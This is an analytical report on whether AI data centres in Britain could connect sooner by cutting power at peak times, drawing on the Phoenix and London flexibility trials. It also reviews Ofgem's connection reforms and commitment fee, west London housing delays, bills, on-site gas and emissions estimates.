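A data centre that agreed to draw less power in the few hours when the network is full could connect before a network company has finished every new line and substation. Engineers size the network for those hours, so a site that can reliably cut its load during them needs less new equipment and may need less new generation.

Suppose the lines into an area can carry 1,000 MW, and existing customers draw 900 MW at their peak. A data centre that always needs full power can be no larger than 100 MW. If it can cut a known share of its load at the peak, the limit rises:

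largest data centre = spare capacity at the peak ÷ (1 − share cut)

| Cut at the peak | Largest data centre |
|---|---|
| None | 100 MW |
| 25% | 133 MW |
| 40% | 167 MW |
| 75% | 400 MW |

Modest cuts therefore free up only a little grid capacity. The bigger sites also fit only if other customers use less power outside the peak than during it. The 400 MW site could run at full power only while those customers drew 600 MW or less.

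### Ways to cut, and which work can wait

Software can reduce a data centre's power use without any new equipment. It can slow each AI chip by limiting its power, give a job fewer chips, or save a job's progress and pause it. An operator with several sites can also move work to another site that has spare chips and power. Moving work from London to Scotland could relieve the power lines around London but would do little to reduce national demand.

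Batteries and on-site generators let a data centre keep computing while it takes less power from the grid. Batteries suit short reductions, because covering 30% of a 500 MW site's load takes 600 MWh of storage for four hours but 10,800 MWh for three days. Generators can run for much longer, but they often burn gas.

Data centres can usually delay training a model or running "batch" work, where nobody needs each answer straight away, but they can't make someone wait three hours for a chatbot's reply. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026), on its plans for faster and more flexible connections, includes feedback that AI training sites may be more flexible than cloud data centres. Trials on AI chips are therefore a poor guide to most of Britain's existing data centres.

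### The Phoenix and London trials

In May 2025 Emerald AI, which makes power-management software for data centres, tested the software on 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle site in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours during the local peak on two days. The local utilities set the terms, which included changing power gradually over 15 minutes at the start and end of each cut, with no surge in use afterwards.

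The team sorted the computing jobs into four classes. Jobs in the strictest class, such as live services, were not allowed to lose any speed. Those in the other three were allowed to lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% on average over three to six hours. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job exceeded its limit.

The researchers chose the limits themselves after consulting industry partners, which makes this result less impressive. When each job is weighted by the number of machines it used, the limits allowed the cluster to lose between 25% and 38% of its computing, depending on the mix of jobs, so a 25% power cut was not a very hard target. The result would be more convincing if paying customers had accepted the same limits.

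Colangelo and colleagues also found that moderate power limits slowed the initial training of models more than they slowed later adjustments to a model or answers to users' requests. Power limits can therefore slow the work that is easiest to postpone more than they slow other work.

The London trial, in December 2025, was harder. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes five days of tests on 96 newer Nvidia chips, drawing 130 kW, at a site run by the cloud company Nebius. National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, sent the instructions, some with no warning. The software also had no information about when jobs would start or finish.

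One test recreated the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. Another recreated the surge in demand when millions of football viewers put the kettle on at half-time. In other tests the cluster cut its power use by 40% in about a minute, and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs kept running at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed the rest.

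National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports more than 200 simulated grid events, but Williams and colleagues describe 22 events containing more than 200 separate power targets. The cluster met all of the targets. Its jobs, including the "high-priority" ones, were training, adjustments to existing models and batch work, which can often wait. The London tests therefore don't show what would happen at a site that mainly serves users who expect immediate replies.

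Another experiment did cover that kind of work, using artificial requests from a benchmarking tool. The researchers limited the power of an 80-chip cluster in Virginia for three hours, and software sent some of its requests to an identical cluster in Chicago. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of a reply, which few would notice. But little work moved, raising power use in Chicago by only 3.1 kW, about 5% of that cluster's 60 kW.

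Emerald AI employs 13 of the London paper's 18 authors, and both National Grid and Nvidia have invested in the company. The reported reductions in power use are fairly trustworthy, since utilities chose many of the targets and meters can confirm the results. The claims that these reductions did not harm computing work need to be tested by customers with real deadlines.

### From one cluster to a 500 MW campus

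A 500 MW campus would draw about 3,800 times as much power as the London cluster. Nvidia lists further trials with Emerald AI in Chicago, Virginia and Portland. National Grid calls the London trial the blueprint for Aurora, a site of nearly 100 MW that Nvidia operates in Virginia. Measured cuts at Aurora would be much better evidence of what the projects in Britain's queue could do.

The basic method should scale well, because the software can limit each chip separately. Other parts of a large site are harder:

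- The London measurements covered the computer racks but not the building's cooling. At a site that just met the government's efficiency target of 1.3, a 30% cut in computing power would reduce the total by only 23% until the cooling slowed down too.
- The software in the trials had many small jobs to choose from. A campus that trains one very large model has a single job, so the operator may have to slow all of it.
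- Co-location firms often don't control the servers in their buildings. Their tenants would have to agree to the cuts, probably in return for lower rent.
- A 40% cut at a 500 MW site removes 200 MW of demand in about a minute. NESO would need to coordinate cuts that large, and also the return to normal if several campuses came back at once.

National Grid says that with over 6 GW of data centres on the grid by 2030, AI sites could free up more than 2 GW when needed. A cut of a third would achieve this if every site were running at full power and were as flexible as the London cluster. But NESO's forecast implies average use of 44%. At that level, 6 GW of data centres would draw 2.6 GW, and cuts of 30% to 40% would free up about 0.8 to 1.1 GW. That would still be useful, as it is up to about a sixth of last winter's safety margin.

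### How much load could a flexible system take?

Duke University's 2025 study of the United States is the best-known attempt to model data centres cutting their power use on request across a whole country. Colangelo and colleagues cite recent research of this kind, which found that the US could take up to 100 GW of new data centres without extensive new power stations or lines if those data centres cut their use by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year. Colangelo and colleagues describe this as far less than 1% of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. They may have meant the energy forgone, which would be under 0.6% of a year's use.

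The estimate must depend on spare capacity at the peak, or on much deeper cuts in some hours, because a 25% cut alone can't explain the whole result. If a system had no spare capacity at its peak, 100 GW of data centres running at three quarters of their normal power would still be 75 GW too much.

Britain would also need a different pattern of cuts from the Phoenix trial, which dealt with a few hours of heavy air-conditioning use. Britain's most difficult periods are likely to be cold, still spells, when people need more heat and wind farms produce little, and these can last for days. Two hundred hours is just over eight days, so two or three long spells could use up the whole year's allowance. The hours of highest demand also aren't always the hardest to supply. Last winter's peak came on a windy evening when Britain was exporting power.

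The longest cut in the London trial lasted ten hours. A 30% cut lasting three days would postpone about 22 hours of normal work. A site with 10% more computing capacity than it normally uses would need about nine days to catch up, and another cold spell could arrive before it finished. Some operators might accept this in exchange for a much earlier connection, but it would be far more disruptive than anything in the trials.

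Flexible computing probably suits local network problems better. Lines may be overloaded for only a few hours on winter evenings, or after a fault elsewhere, so a ten-hour cut would often be enough. The strongest case for flexible data centres in Britain is therefore that they could connect with fewer new lines and substations. There is less evidence that they would reduce the need for power stations.

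### What Ofgem would offer, and what it might require

Ofgem wants to turn this flexibility into standard connection agreements. Many of the 120 respondents to its call for input gave no opinion on some of the proposals. Ofgem counted:

| Proposal | For | Against | Data centre developers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build and own high-voltage equipment | 72 | 5 | 29 |
| Flexibility agreements | 61 | 5 | 19 |
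| Phased connections | 59 | 3 | 24 |
| Non-firm connections | 43 | 11 | 17 |
| Developers build equipment and transfer it | 25 | 2 | 10 |

Support was weaker for non-firm connections than for phased ones, which is another reason not to read the 81% in NESO's survey as consent to interruptions.

A phased connection doesn't depend on the trial results, because the data centre never has to cut its use. It can open with part of its capacity while the network company finishes its work. The main risk is that a later stage of the connection is delayed after the developer has already paid for the building. Developers also told Ofgem they find it hard to forecast their needs far in advance.

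Non-firm connections worry lenders more. Respondents wanted a limit on cuts to a site's power, clear notice periods and compensation terms, and a defined route to a firm connection. Some said distribution operators had offered non-firm terms with very high levels of cuts. Without a limit, an investor can't tell how much computing the site will be able to sell.

Some sites, though, might be able to accept a non-firm connection with little disruption. A data centre with a 500 MW contract that uses a quarter of it, like many existing sites, draws 125 MW. Its operator could agree to stay below 350 MW when the network is most strained without slowing any computing, and the network company could offer the other 150 MW to another customer. Ofgem is considering making developers disclose how quickly they expect to increase their use and how much of their capacity they will need. This would help network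 companies find such sites and would improve NESO's forecasts.

Developers have also suggested an "N-1 connection". Engineers use N-1 to describe a network with one component out of service, and planning standards generally require the network to keep supplying customers when this happens. Ofgem has not settled the terms, but the customer would presumably accept power cuts when a line or transformer failed, in return for using capacity that the network company normally keeps in reserve. Such faults are rare, so this might suit a data centre well. The data centre would have to cut its power use very quickly and reliably, and the London trial tested this on a small scale.

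Ofgem says existing rules allow network companies to offer tailored terms. The companies say they have too many enquiries to design individual agreements and worry about appearing to favour some customers. A published menu of standard terms would help with both problems, and Ofgem planned to give an update on the available agreements in autumn 2026.

In February Ofgem was considering whether to make flexible power use a condition of connection for data centres. By June it was putting voluntary schemes first, with compulsory cuts as a possible last resort when the system is under severe stress. Ofgem argues that NESO could plan less cautiously and connect more data centres if it could fall back on compulsory cuts when demand turned out too high.

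This is a sensible argument, but the backstop moves some of the risk from the grid to the data centres' investors. Ofgem expects it can give only a range for how often the cuts might happen. It should also say how deep they could be. A training site might manage a 30% cut for an evening, but a complete disconnection would force any data centre to shut down or rely on its own power supply.

Ofgem planned to consult on the backstop in autumn 2026. At about the same time, a new taskforce on flexibility was due to report to the AI Energy Council, which advises the government on powering AI. NESO's Demand Expert Group is working on technical rules for large loads. Some respondents said the current rules are based on assumptions made for power stations and should reflect how large data centres behave.

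### Letting developers build their own high-voltage equipment

Ofgem also hopes to speed up connections by letting developers do more of the construction. In England and Wales, large customers have traditionally received a lower-voltage connection, with the transmission owner building the substation that reduces the voltage. A very large data centre might be better off connecting at 275 or 400 kilovolts and building its own substation. Customers in Scotland can already get high-voltage offers, and Ofgem is working with NESO and National Grid to make them available in England and Wales.

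To own the equipment, a developer needs either a transmission licence, which Ofgem wrote with large networks in mind, or an individual exemption from the energy secretary. Ofgem considered publishing its interpretation of the law but decided this would not give lenders enough certainty. It is now developing a licence for "independent transmission owners", drawing on the one for independent owners of local networks. The government may also create a class exemption, which would let a category of projects go ahead without individual applications.

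Some developers would rather build the equipment themselves and then hand it to the transmission owner. They can currently do this only in limited cases, such as when the site is within 2 km of the transmission network and nobody else could share the equipment. Ofgem has decided to widen this option using its powers under the Planning and Infrastructure Act. It cites Ireland, where developers have had more freedom to do this for over 20 years and most customers choose it. In case studies there, some projects finished 11 months sooner and cost about 20% less. These are examples rather than averages, and developers probably choose to build the connections that are easiest for them.

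Opponents of a class exemption told Ofgem that it could weaken system security and accountability. Transmission owners have a duty to design a safe and efficient network, which is harder if many companies own pieces of it. A badly built private substation could also affect other customers. Ofgem is considering standard engineering designs and requiring developers to deal with defects for a period after a transfer. It also says other consumers should not pay more because a developer chose to build.

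These safeguards seem reasonable, but they will take time to put in place. Ofgem planned its first consultation on the new licence for autumn 2026 and a later one on the detailed conditions. Some respondents warned that the process could take several years. Rules that separate transmission from other energy businesses may also prevent some developers from holding the licence.

Having more builders won't necessarily mean more substations, because developers and transmission owners would compete for the same materials and skilled workers. A developer that finished its own substation a year early might still have to wait for National Grid to strengthen the lines behind it, unless it accepted a phased or non-firm connection in the meantime.

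## Local cases and cost estimates: homes, bills, gas and emissions

The queue for power has already delayed new homes in west London. Affordable housing developers told the Greater London Authority (GLA) in April 2022 that SSEN had quoted them connection dates in the 2030s. The GLA's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints*, an update from that November, attributed the delays to a rapid influx of requests for large connections. These had used up the available capacity on the local and national networks in Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow.

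Some press reports called this a ban on new housing. The GLA denied that, but accepted that the wait might delay some homes.

The network companies found a partial solution within months. Until then, any development that needed more than 1 megavolt-ampere (MVA, roughly 1 MW, or enough for about 200 homes) had to pass a check on how it would affect the transmission network, or wait for major upgrades if it failed. From September 2022, developers could skip the check if they added no more than 1 MVA a year. A scheme of 1,000 homes would reach its full 5 MVA in five years, which may be about as long as the homes would take to build. The rule doesn't help large data centres. One near Heathrow, which Hounslow councillors approved in August 2026, needs 80 MVA (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*) and would take 80 years to connect fully at 1 MVA a year.

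SSEN applied the new rule to 66 housing customers it had made offers to. It found that 42 could now connect and 22 might still need local work, which it expected to take 18 to 36 months. The other two, both very large, still had to wait for the transmission network.

By February 2025 the Greater London Authority (GLA) had helped to unlock at least 11,690 homes, nearly all the stalled homes with planning permission that it knew of, according to its web page *West London electricity capacity constraints*. "Unlocked" means that a scheme can go ahead, not that anyone has moved in. The London Assembly press release *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) blurs this distinction by describing over 12,000 homes as connected by early 2025.

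The GLA gave newer figures in evidence published by the London Assembly (2025). By September 2025, it had directly helped 21 housing schemes totalling 12,674 homes, and the network companies' measures had secured connections for another 28 schemes totalling 8,969 homes. The GLA was still helping only two housing schemes in the area. These figures cover only the schemes the GLA knows about, because connection offers are confidential, and they don't show how long each home was delayed.

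### Data centres or slow network building?

Housing alone was very unlikely to have filled the network. The 66 housing customers in SSEN's review wanted about 147 MVA in total. *London’s Data Centre Future Growth Forecasts and Strategic Insights* (2025), a study for the GLA by the engineering consultancy Buro Happold, reports that the average data centre in National Grid's London queue has requested about 165 MW, which is more than all of those housing customers combined.

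Much of the shortage existed only in contracts. SSEN called the network "contractually constrained", meaning it had promised capacity to customers who were not necessarily using it. When SSEN audited its queue in summer 2022, it removed over 200 MVA of requests, more than the 66 housing customers wanted in total. Most of this did not help the homes immediately, because other customers were ahead of them in the queue. The 1 MVA rule then let many homes connect without new transmission lines. Arup's *West London Local Area Energy Plan* (2023) named data centres and redevelopment as the main holders of reserved capacity.

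The shortage has lasted because the electricity network is slow to build. A new substation at Uxbridge Moor, with about 1.8 GW for data centres around Slough and Hillingdon, is due in 2029. A new overhead line into the area is not due until 2036 or 2037. In evidence to the London Assembly, techUK blamed rules that stop network companies from investing ahead of demand, so they start planning for a data centre only after its developer applies. Building the network then usually takes longer than building the data centre.

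In May 2025 NESO and Ofgem raised the threshold for the transmission check from 1 MVA to 5 MVA, but only for generators. The GLA wants the same change for homes, which would help without new cables.

Data centres' reservations of grid capacity probably caused most of the initial delay to new homes in west London, and slow network construction has kept the area short of capacity since. The GLA has found no comparable housing delays elsewhere in London, although data centres face long waits across the city. This suggests that data centres delay homes mainly where many data centres compete for the same part of the network.

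### What the Buro Happold study adds

City Hall published the study in June 2026. Some reports date it to July because Buro Happold publicised it on 27 July, as New Energy World's *Great Britain moves to expel speculative data centre projects* (2026) explains.

Buro Happold found 99 operating data centres in London and 26 in planning. Signed contracts in the connection queues total 8.4 GW, about eleven times the 0.76 GW that Buro Happold's energy chapter gives for existing sites. The Mayor of London's *Mayor sets ambition for London to be global leader* (2026) describes the 0.76 GW as peak demand, but it is probably capacity, because the figure comes from property firms' market data. Official meter readings imply that London's data centres draw only about 0.2 GW on average.

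The study estimates waits of 7 to 13 years for a London connection, compared with 3 to 7 in other European markets. Elsewhere it gives "up to 5 to 10 years", so these estimates are rough. It also uses the connection queue and NESO's scenarios to forecast 8 to 11 GW of data centres in London by 2050. This looks high, because the NESO figures in the study imply about 4 to 12 GW. They put the national total for 2050 at 6 GW to what should presumably read 14.5 GW, with 60% to 80% of it in London.

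The study also cites UK Power Networks data showing that the average data centre's peak demand is 43% of its contracted capacity. If the same were true of London's new sites, 8.4 GW of contracts would lead to a peak of at most 3.6 GW. Buro Happold expects use to rise because owners of existing sites are looking for ways to use their spare capacity.

The study does not estimate how many homes future data centres will delay. Buro Happold calls for more research into whether planned upgrades can serve both data centres and other customers. The London Assembly's planning committee wants the government to give data centres their own planning category so that councils can plan for their energy use. The mayor has promised a data centre policy in the next London Plan.

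### How data centres could change other people's bills

The delays in west London happened, but the effect of data centres on bills is harder to observe because many other things also change bills. Data centres could raise or lower them.

A developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its own site. Customers share the cost of strengthening the wider network through charges that their suppliers pass on. National Grid plans to invest nearly £3 billion in London over five years, partly for data centres. Building could also become more expensive. *UK Data Centres* (2026), from the research centre CETEx, points out that data centres compete for the electricians and engineers who build wind farms and grid equipment.

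More customers can also lower what everyone pays for the existing network, because much of its cost is fixed. Matt Evans of techUK made this argument to MPs in June, in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026). British industry is using less electricity, so households could pay more of the fixed costs unless new customers share them. Evans did not estimate the saving.

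Which effect is larger depends on how much new network the data centres need and whether they are built. The table illustrates this with made-up round numbers and assumes that all customers pay the same network charge per megawatt-hour (MWh).

| Example | Network cost per year | Electricity used | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new data centres | £10 billion | 250 TWh | £40 |
| Data centres use 20 TWh, no new network | £10 billion | 270 TWh | £37 |
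| They need £0.8 billion a year of new network | £10.8 billion | 270 TWh | £40 |
| They need £2 billion a year | £12 billion | 270 TWh | £44 |
| Companies build the £2 billion network, but no data centres open | £12 billion | 250 TWh | £48 |

In the last case, a home that uses 2.7 MWh a year would pay about £22 more. Real charges are more complicated, and if a developer withdraws, its securities should cover some of the cost. But the example shows how speculative projects can affect bills as well as the queue.

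Data centres also affect the wholesale price of electricity. The most expensive power station needed in each period generally sets the price for everyone, and in Britain it often burns gas. If data centres are built faster than new wind and solar farms, gas will set the price more often. If data centre owners pay for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, prices could fall on windy days, though not on still winter evenings.

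Someone also has to cover the cost of the electricity discount for AI Growth Zones. At the 44% rate of use in NESO's forecast, a 500 MW data centre would use about 1.9 TWh a year. Every £10 off the price per MWh would save its owner about £19 million a year, or £44 million if it ran at full power.

There is a reasonable case for a discount in some places. Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to England can carry, and NESO then pays wind farms to switch off. A data centre in Scotland could use some of that power, and the money NESO saved could fund the discount. But the data centre would also draw power when there was little wind, which would save NESO nothing. Other customers would gain only if NESO's savings over the year exceeded the discount. Publishing both figures for each zone would show where that is the case.

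### Data centres that turn to gas

Some developers are trying to avoid the electricity queue by generating their own power from gas. According to *Pipe dream* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), Ofgem reported in June that applications to join the gas network had risen, mainly because data centres wanted to open earlier. The gas companies had about 117 active cases, ranging from enquiries to formal applications. Their trade body, Future Energy Networks, said in April that a new gas connection typically takes six months to two years.

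Cadent, which runs London's gas network north of the Thames, told Buro Happold that it had received more interest from data centres since early 2025 than in all previous years combined. Much of this interest came from west London and Slough, where the electricity network is most constrained.

Most of the 117 cases may not go ahead, but seven data centres have secured gas connections. Future Energy Networks puts their total at 15.4 TWh of gas, apparently per year. Anthony at GridteamAI calculates that this would generate 6 to 8 TWh of electricity, assuming 40% to 50% efficiency. That is more than the 4.5 TWh that all commercial data centres in Great Britain took from the grid in 2024. The seven sites may use far less gas, because some may want it only as a backup and, as with electricity, developers may have booked more than they need.

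Oliver Hayes of the environmental charity Global Action Plan told MPs about a proposed data centre at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, whose developer plans 300 MW of gas generation on site and no grid connection. The government has allowed the developer to use the national planning system, but the developer has not yet applied for permission.

The Greater London Authority has not assessed the combined effect of Ealing's data centres on nitrogen oxide pollution, according to *EIR* (2026), its reply to an information request. Developers have to submit air quality assessments with their own planning applications.

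### Does this gas count towards Clean Power 2030?

The energy department's method counts electricity that businesses generate for themselves, so an ordinary gas engine at a data centre counts towards the target. The method excludes most gas-fired combined heat and power plants, which also use their waste heat. The government reasoned that generating electricity is not these plants' main purpose and that their emissions fall under industry's share of the carbon budget.

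This could become a loophole for data centres that use the heat from their gas engines, perhaps to run their cooling or warm nearby homes. They might fall outside the count even though their main purpose is to power computers. The technical annex does not mention data centres, so the government should say how it will treat them.

Under NESO's framing of the target, gas without carbon capture can provide less than 5% of Great Britain's electricity in a typical year. One of NESO's two pathways for 2030 includes 18.1 TWh of this gas power. If the seven sites generated 6 to 8 TWh beyond what the pathway includes, gas would stay below 5% only if total generation reached nearly 500 TWh or more. Generation is very unlikely to reach that level by 2030, since it is about 50% above the UK's current demand.

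### The campaigners' letter and the emissions estimates

The February letter from Friends of the Earth, Foxglove and four other organisations came eight days before Ofgem's call for input. The groups asked the government to require three things in its planning policy for data centres:

- The government should assess the combined effect of new data centres on carbon budgets and water supplies.
- Every developer should publish a full environmental assessment, covering emissions from construction and operation, water use and pollution from backup generators.
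- Every developer should prove that its site would not raise the UK's total emissions, by funding enough new, local renewable power and storage to run it in every hour of the year.

The request for disclosure is easy to justify because some developers already estimate their sites' emissions. Google's planning documents for a site in Essex give a net increase of 568,727 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

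Matching data centres' electricity use with new renewable power in every hour would be far harder. A 500 MW site running at full power would need 36,000 MWh of storage to get through three days without wind or sun, and very few developers could afford that. CETEx estimates that powering data centres entirely from renewables could also take up to 610,000 hectares of land in a high-demand scenario, although farmers can usually keep working the land between wind turbines.

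When the groups wrote, the government's estimate of emissions from AI computing was far too low. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a forecast for AI computing, based on modelling by the consultancy McKinsey. DSIT's *Compute evidence annex* put the UK's emissions from AI computing at 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes by 2035. Google's estimate for its one site in Essex is four times the top of that range.

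The top figure was for 11.2 GW of AI computing, according to Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*. If that computing ran at half capacity, the figure would work out to only about 3 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, less than a hundredth of what a gas power station produces.

In April, DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) corrected the estimate to 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions. Computer Weekly described this as a roughly hundredfold increase, which is about right if the old figures were annual, because the new ones average 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year.

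DSIT expects emissions near the bottom of the range if the government cleans up the grid. On-site gas could undermine this, because even a completely clean grid would not reduce its emissions. Burning 15.4 TWh of gas would release roughly 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the seven connections alone could emit 28 million tonnes over ten years.

The government says its modelling for the Seventh Carbon Budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, already includes data centres' demand within its broader economic projections. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, told MPs this in a reply in February and said officials would test several levels of demand, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026). His reply came two months before DSIT's correction, so the government should confirm that the tests include the higher figures.

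### The industry's reply on clean power, investment and jobs

Evans told MPs that data centres help pay for renewable power. The sector has contracts to buy about 60% of the output of Moray West, an 800 MW wind farm off Scotland. If the wind farm produces 45% of its maximum output over a year, that share comes to about 1.9 TWh, or about 40% of the electricity commercial data centres used in 2024.

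This is a substantial contribution, but the committee's chair, Toby Perkins, questioned its value. A wind farm cuts emissions when it replaces fossil fuels, so there may be no reduction if a data centre uses the extra power. The contracts help most if Moray West's owners could not have financed it without them. They also don't guarantee clean power at any particular hour, which is why the campaigners asked for hourly matching.

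techUK estimates that data centres add £4.7 billion a year to the economy. It says faster growth could add another £44 billion in total between 2025 and 2035, or just over £4 billion a year. New Energy World reports the £44 billion as the level the industry could reach by 2035, which could be read as an annual figure, about ten times larger. In 2023 techUK's members estimated that power shortages around London could prevent about £5.5 billion of investment in data centres.

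The case for jobs is weaker. Buro Happold cites evidence from Virginia that construction brings large early gains, but notes that data centres have done little for local economies in the long term because they employ few people once open. Much of the £44 billion would presumably have to come from other businesses that use the computing, which may be far from the site.

Industry witnesses also argued that the worst fears about energy use are unrealistic because most projects in the queue will never be built. Evans estimated that powering all of them would cost about £75 billion a year. Dawn Childs, a director of Pure Data Centres Group, said customers would not want large AI data centres in Britain because electricity is too expensive. Childs said a 100 MW site costs £250 million a year more to power in Britain than in cheaper countries.

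The £250 million saving can't be right if Evans's figure is. Evans assumed 50 to 75 GW running at 80% of capacity, which implies a price of about £140 to £215 per MWh. At that price, a 100 MW site running at full power all year would have an electricity bill of £125 million to £190 million, which is less than the amount it would supposedly save by moving. High prices are still a good reason to doubt that developers will build most of the queue.

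Hayes replied that several very large projects are already going through planning, including a 600 MW data centre in Havering, east London. If it opens at close to that size, Childs's prediction will have been wrong.

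## Ofgem's proposed fee and milestones: consultation and financial modelling

Rules that Ofgem proposed on 29 July 2026 would require a developer with a 600 MW connection, about the size of the data centre planned for Havering, to put up between £142.5 million and £427.5 million to keep its place in the queue. The developer would get the money back once the connection went live but lose it by withdrawing. Ofgem hopes that developers with no real plan to build will leave the queue rather than risk the money.

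The Curate proposals consist of this commitment fee and a set of milestones at which developers would have to show that they have a customer, equipment on order, enough money and a certified design. The consultation on both closed on 16 September 2026.

### Who would pay, and when

The fee would apply to data centres of 40 MW or more. Ofgem chose this threshold because larger projects account for 99% of the capacity in the data centre queue. On the distribution networks, the fee would apply only to projects that need a Transmission Entry Assessment, a check of how a local project affects the national network. Ofgem found five distribution projects above 40 MW that did not need one, all due to connect in 2027 or 2028.

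Developers already in the queue would also have to secure the fee. A few respondents to the February call for input had asked Ofgem to apply new charges only to future projects, but that would have exempted the projects already in the queue, which Ofgem wants to shorten.

To "secure" the fee, a developer guarantees it with a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a bond. What happens next depends on the project:

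| Event | Effect on the fee |
|---|---|
| Developer accepts a Gate 2 offer | It secures the whole fee |
| Connection goes live | It gets the security back |
| Developer withdraws, or loses its place for breaking the rules | It forfeits the whole fee |
| Developer reduces its capacity | It forfeits the fee on the megawatts it gives up |
| Developer increases its capacity | It secures more |
| Data centre becomes another kind of project | Developer forfeits the whole fee |
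| Another kind of project becomes a data centre | Developer secures the fee from then on |

Forfeited money would go to consumers through lower charges for using the transmission network. If a site combined a data centre with something else, such as a power station, the fee would apply only to the data centre's share of the capacity.

Ofgem would exempt data centres that are due to energise within six months of the fee's introduction. Developers who had already signed an offer under the reformed process would have three months to provide the security, and those with an unsigned offer would have two. It is unclear whether developers who had signed could still leave without paying during those three months. Ofgem says that anyone who leaves after the fee takes effect would owe the amount already secured, but these developers would not have secured anything yet. Ofgem should settle this, because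 many speculative developers would probably decide whether to leave during those months.

NESO could later raise the fee with Ofgem's approval, and existing projects would have to make up the difference. Developers unwilling to do so could leave within three months and get their security back. This is fair to developers, but it would also let speculative ones leave for free whenever the fee rose. Ofgem is considering reviews as often as twice a year, and the fee would be less of a deterrent to a developer that expected regular increases.

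The rule on reducing capacity also seems likely to backfire. Ofgem expects the fee to encourage developers to "right size" their requests, and it probably would before they sign. But a developer that signed for 500 MW and then found it needed only 300 MW would lose between £47.5 million and £142.5 million by giving up the other 200 MW, and nothing by keeping it until energisation. Existing data centres draw far less than they have booked, so Ofgem should want developers to return spare capacity early, and a lower charge for early reductions would help.

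### How Ofgem calculates the fee

Ofgem proposes a simple formula:

fee = contracted capacity in MW × £9.5 million × a percentage from 2.5% to 7.5%

At Ofgem's average building cost of £9.5 million per MW, the fee would be between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW.

| Connection | Fee at 2.5% | Fee at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | £9.5 million | £28.5 million |
| 100 MW | £23.75 million | £71.25 million |
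| 500 MW | £118.75 million | £356.25 million |
| 1,500 MW | £356.25 million | £1.07 billion |
| Every project above 40 MW in the July queue | about £17 billion | about £51 billion |

The cost estimate comes from figures developers gave NESO and the distribution operators in spring 2026. Ofgem's tables cover 200 projects. The unweighted average for those above 50 MW is just under £9.6 million per MW, so £9.5 million is a fair summary of the developers' figures.

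Very large projects cost less per megawatt, though, with a median of £5.9 million among the 19 transmission projects of 500 MW or more. A developer with that cost would have to secure 4% to 12% of it, rather than the nominal 2.5% to 7.5%. Ofgem considered different rates for different sizes but worried that developers would split their projects to qualify for a lower rate. It also thought it had too little data on the largest sites.

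Ofgem does not say whether the £9.5 million includes computers. Its financial model assumes the developer earns rent, which suggests the figure covers the building and its power and cooling equipment. The chips in an AI data centre can cost more than the building, so the fee would be a smaller share of total investment for a company that installs computers at its own site.

The percentage is much harder to justify than the building cost. Ofgem could not put a value on the harm that speculative projects cause, or on scarce grid capacity, and it describes the choice of percentage as a matter of regulatory judgement. It has no target for the size of the queue. Ofgem looked at fees in Spain, Texas and Georgia, which are all far lower, but considers them imperfect guides.

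### What respondents preferred

In February, Ofgem had asked for views on four designs:

- Option 1A was a deposit that the developer gets back all at once.
- Option 1B was a deposit that the developer gets back in stages, as the project passes milestones.
- Option 2 was a deposit that grows over time. Its model was the charge for power stations and batteries in Ofgem's *Connection and Use of System Code (CUSC) CMP448* (2025).
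- Option 3 was an upfront fee that the developer never gets back.

Of the 120 respondents, 76 (63%) supported some kind of financial mechanism, 14 opposed one and 30 gave no view. Support was slightly higher among the 40 respondents that Ofgem identified as data centre developers, who would have to secure the fee, with 28 (70%) in favour. Many of them presumably think that weaker projects are holding up their own.

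However, they were supporting a fee with no stated amount. A few respondents told Ofgem that they needed example amounts before they could give a firm view. The 76 responses are good evidence that the industry accepts the principle of a fee, but they do not show support for one of £237,500 per MW or more.

| Option | All supporters | Data centre developers | Ofgem's score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
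| 1A | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| 1B | 31 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 36 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | not given | not scored |

Some respondents supported more than one option. Those who liked Option 1B thought staged refunds would reward progress throughout a project. Supporters of Option 2 expected a growing deposit to make developers reconsider weak projects at each step. Option 1A appealed to respondents who wanted a simple system with little room for gaming, but critics pointed out that a rich, slow-moving developer could pay the deposit and stay in the queue without making progress.

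Ofgem dropped Option 3 because a developer that can never recover its money has no further reason to hurry or withdraw. It then chose a version of Option 1A, the least popular of the three remaining options.

### The objective that decided the scoring

Ofgem gave each option up to five points on four equally weighted objectives:

| Objective | 1A | 1B | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage less viable projects | 5 | 4 | 3 |
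| Encourage developers of weak projects to leave | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Encourage timely progress | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 14 |

All three options score 11 without the simplicity objective, so the result depended on that objective. Ofgem added it after the call for input, in response to feedback.

Simplicity has value here because a better fee that arrived a year late could miss the surge of applications the government expects when NESO reopens the transmission queue. Ofgem also says the scores informed its choice but did not determine it.

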